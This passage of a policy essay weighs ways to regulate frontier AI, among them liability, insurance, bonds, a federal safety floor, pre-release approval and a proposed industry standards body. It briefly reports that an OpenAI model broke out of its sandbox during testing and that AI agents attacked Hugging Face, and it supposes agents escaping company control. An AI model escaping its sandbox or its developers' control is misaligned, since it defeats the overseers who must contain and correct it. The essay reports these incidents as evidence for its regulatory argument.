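| Most the company could have to pay | What the precaution saves it each year | Does it spend the $3 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion, the full harm | $10 billion | Yes |
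| $100 billion, everything it owns | $0.5 billion | No |

Society loses $7 billion a year because the company skips the precaution. The law may further reduce what the company has to pay. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, warns that legal protections written for makers of conventional weapons can shield AI companies that sell to the military. It also argues that without common standards, courts will struggle to decide who is liable.

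Liability still works for ordinary harms, such as a hack that costs $50 million, and those may share causes with larger ones. The largest technology companies also have far more to lose than $100 billion, and their executives don't want to die in a pandemic. But the damage from a catastrophe could exceed any company's assets, and the smallest developers would be the least deterred because they have the least to lose.

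Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap. If the law required $700 billion of cover and the insurer charged the expected cost of claims, the precaution would cut the premium by $3.5 billion a year, so the company would take it. The insurer would also have its own reason to inspect. But it would have no history of similar claims to set the premium from, and the same catastrophe could bankrupt it. If it couldn't tell careful companies from careless ones, it would charge them all the same premium, and the precaution would save the company nothing.

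With a bond, a company deposits money in advance and loses it if something specified goes wrong. This stops the owners from paying themselves the money before a disaster, though it doesn't give the company more to lose. Bonds may do more good if the company loses the money after a warning sign instead of after the disaster. Suppose AI agents escape from the company's control in 10 percent of years, and the precaution halves this too. If the company forfeited $70 billion after any such year, which it could afford, the precaution would save it $3.5 billion a year on average. But a company that stands to lose $70 billion for an escape has a strong reason to hide one, so the bond would also need inspectors.

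### The case against fixed rules

None of this shows that a government would choose better. If a legislature had written detailed rules in 2023, it would probably have got some of them wrong, as Amodei feared, and companies would have had to obey them with money and attention they could have spent on real safety work.

The largest companies could also use rules to keep others out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and developers of open models would struggle. If certification costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of its revenue, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. The heads of all three companies called for regulation in the summer of 2026. They may be sincerely worried about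 the danger, but they would also gain from a rule that burdened their smaller rivals more.

Letting companies choose their own compliance route doesn't avoid regulatory capture, because they then write the rules themselves instead of just influencing the regulator who does. The risk of capture is a better reason to let outsiders see and challenge a rule than to have no rule.

A government can repeal a rule that proves too strict, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe that a lax rule or a lax company allowed. This favours caution, but it doesn't settle how much, because delay can also cause irreversible harm. Amodei expects AI to speed up the discovery of treatments, and if he is right, slowing AI could mean that some people die before a treatment arrives.

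### A common floor with choice above it

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a minimum standard for the whole industry. Federal agencies, including the national laboratories, health agencies and intelligence services, would sort AI models into hazard levels and set safeguards for each. It compares these levels to the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The agencies would publish the levels within six months, and independent examiners would work inside the companies.

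A floor repairs the third premise because it leaves room for real differences between companies but limits the risk from the worst of them. In the example of the five developers, a floor that required each to keep its risk at or below 1 percent would cut the total from 5.4 to 1.4 percent. The four careful developers might treat the floor as a target and relax, but even if the risk from each rose to 1 percent, the total would be 4.9 percent, still lower than without the floor.

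The example assumes that examiners can measure a 1 percent risk, and they can't. A real floor would have to specify things examiners can check, such as who may copy the weights and what tests a company must run. A company could meet every requirement and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought of. Six months is also very little time to write standards in a field where the Council on Foreign Relations article finds no settled science, so the agencies would need to correct the first version often.

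The Trump administration would have to write such a floor, and Rubio-Licht reports that the administration doesn't believe AI poses the kind of risks the industry warns about. Small developers have a more practical objection, since a fixed cost burdens them most. Exempting models below the frontier would mostly answer it.

### Outside approval before release

Amodei goes further and wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified outsider would have to test any model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

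This repairs the fourth premise, because someone outside the company can correct a bad choice before the public is harmed. The main drawback is delay. Suppose a review holds back each model for a month, losing $5 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The review is worth the delay if it lowers each model's chance of causing a catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. It is hard to say whether a review would achieve this, because an examiner who relied on tests like the biology exam would have to hold back nearly every model or let nearly every model through.

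Approval before release also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's model broke out of its sandbox during testing, and so did the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An inspector waiting for a finished product would have missed both incidents. Evaluators inside the company might have seen them, which is an argument for combining such evaluators with approval before release.

The federal government's recent conduct is another reason for concern. Under the voluntary scheme of June 2026, companies may give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. The law firm WilmerHale notes in its summary, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), that the scheme creates no licence, compulsory test or veto. That same month, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's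 Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The think tank calls the result a licensing system that is "'voluntary' in name only".

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. A president who can block a release for undisclosed reasons can use that power to punish a company for its politics. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standard-setters and auditors instead of a regulator under White House control.

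These critics object to secret and unchecked power more than to testing. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to take the risks of frontier AI seriously. Amodei tries to meet the objection by proposing to limit the government to the four dangers and add protections against favouritism. Published standards and a right of appeal would help too, though they would add to the delay.

### A rule against weakening

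A third possibility is to let companies write their own frameworks but forbid them from lowering the protection they have promised. This addresses the weakness in the second premise, which is that companies can quickly make their practices worse. It would make the Paris Agreement's progression rule binding on individual companies.

The rule would need careful wording, because a company sometimes has good reason to relax a safeguard. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests but also blocks 5,000 harmless ones a day. Engineers then build a filter that still stops 99 but blocks only 750 harmless ones. A rule against blocking fewer requests would forbid this improvement, so it would be better to have a rule against letting more dangerous requests through. Someone would then have to measure how many get through, and the company shouldn't be the only judge of that.

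The greater problem is that companies would promise less. A developer that can never take back a promise will make only those it is certain to keep, just as governments with binding climate targets would choose easy ones. The rule would also hold the most ambitious companies to high standards while letting careless rivals keep low ones. It therefore works better combined with a minimum standard for all companies than on its own.

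Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause are in effect arguments against such a rule, which would require OpenAI to give up its competitor clause. A compromise would let a company weaken a safeguard only if an outside examiner agreed that the new arrangement was at least as safe or that the old one had never worked.

### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a body that would combine several of these ideas. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

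The body would first set the benchmark scores that qualify a model as "frontier-class". Developers would voluntarily share such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whatever country it came from. The body would start with tests written in consultation with developers and later devise secret ones, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also tighten its demands if the danger grew, and even coordinate a slowdown.

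The proposal mainly strengthens the second premise, because a specialist body can revise its tests much faster than Congress can amend a law. It would do less for the fourth premise until passing the tests became compulsory. A voluntary scheme can also miss the riskiest developer. If the four careful developers join and halve their risk but the careless one does not join, total risk falls only from 5.4 to 5.2 percent.

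The most obvious drawback is a loss of independence. Kahn reports that a former head of enforcement at FINRA thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay them now and then than spend what compliance requires. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label brokers as high-risk, it labelled none, although a consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to companies paying for their own credit ratings, a system that lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends using only money from outside the industry to define what "safe" means, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies.

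Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought it better than direct government control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the scheme compulsory.

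Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have the body working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The administration drafted an executive order to create one, but the draft stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Li Jia's article on a Chinese financial news site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

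The three companies decided to go ahead without the government. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described plans to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody had said what it could do to a company that ignored the standards.

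Without government oversight, the plan loses the power to keep a failing model off the American market, which was the part of Hassabis's proposal that would have applied to unwilling developers. According to Li, the organisers don't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, and some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to new competitors. The body would then resemble Responsible Care before outside certification, except that its founders say they want auditors from the start.

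Even the original version had a gap. Kahn points out that a government could build a powerful model for its own military and never offer it for sale in the United States. Standards for the American market would not apply to it, although it could endanger people everywhere.
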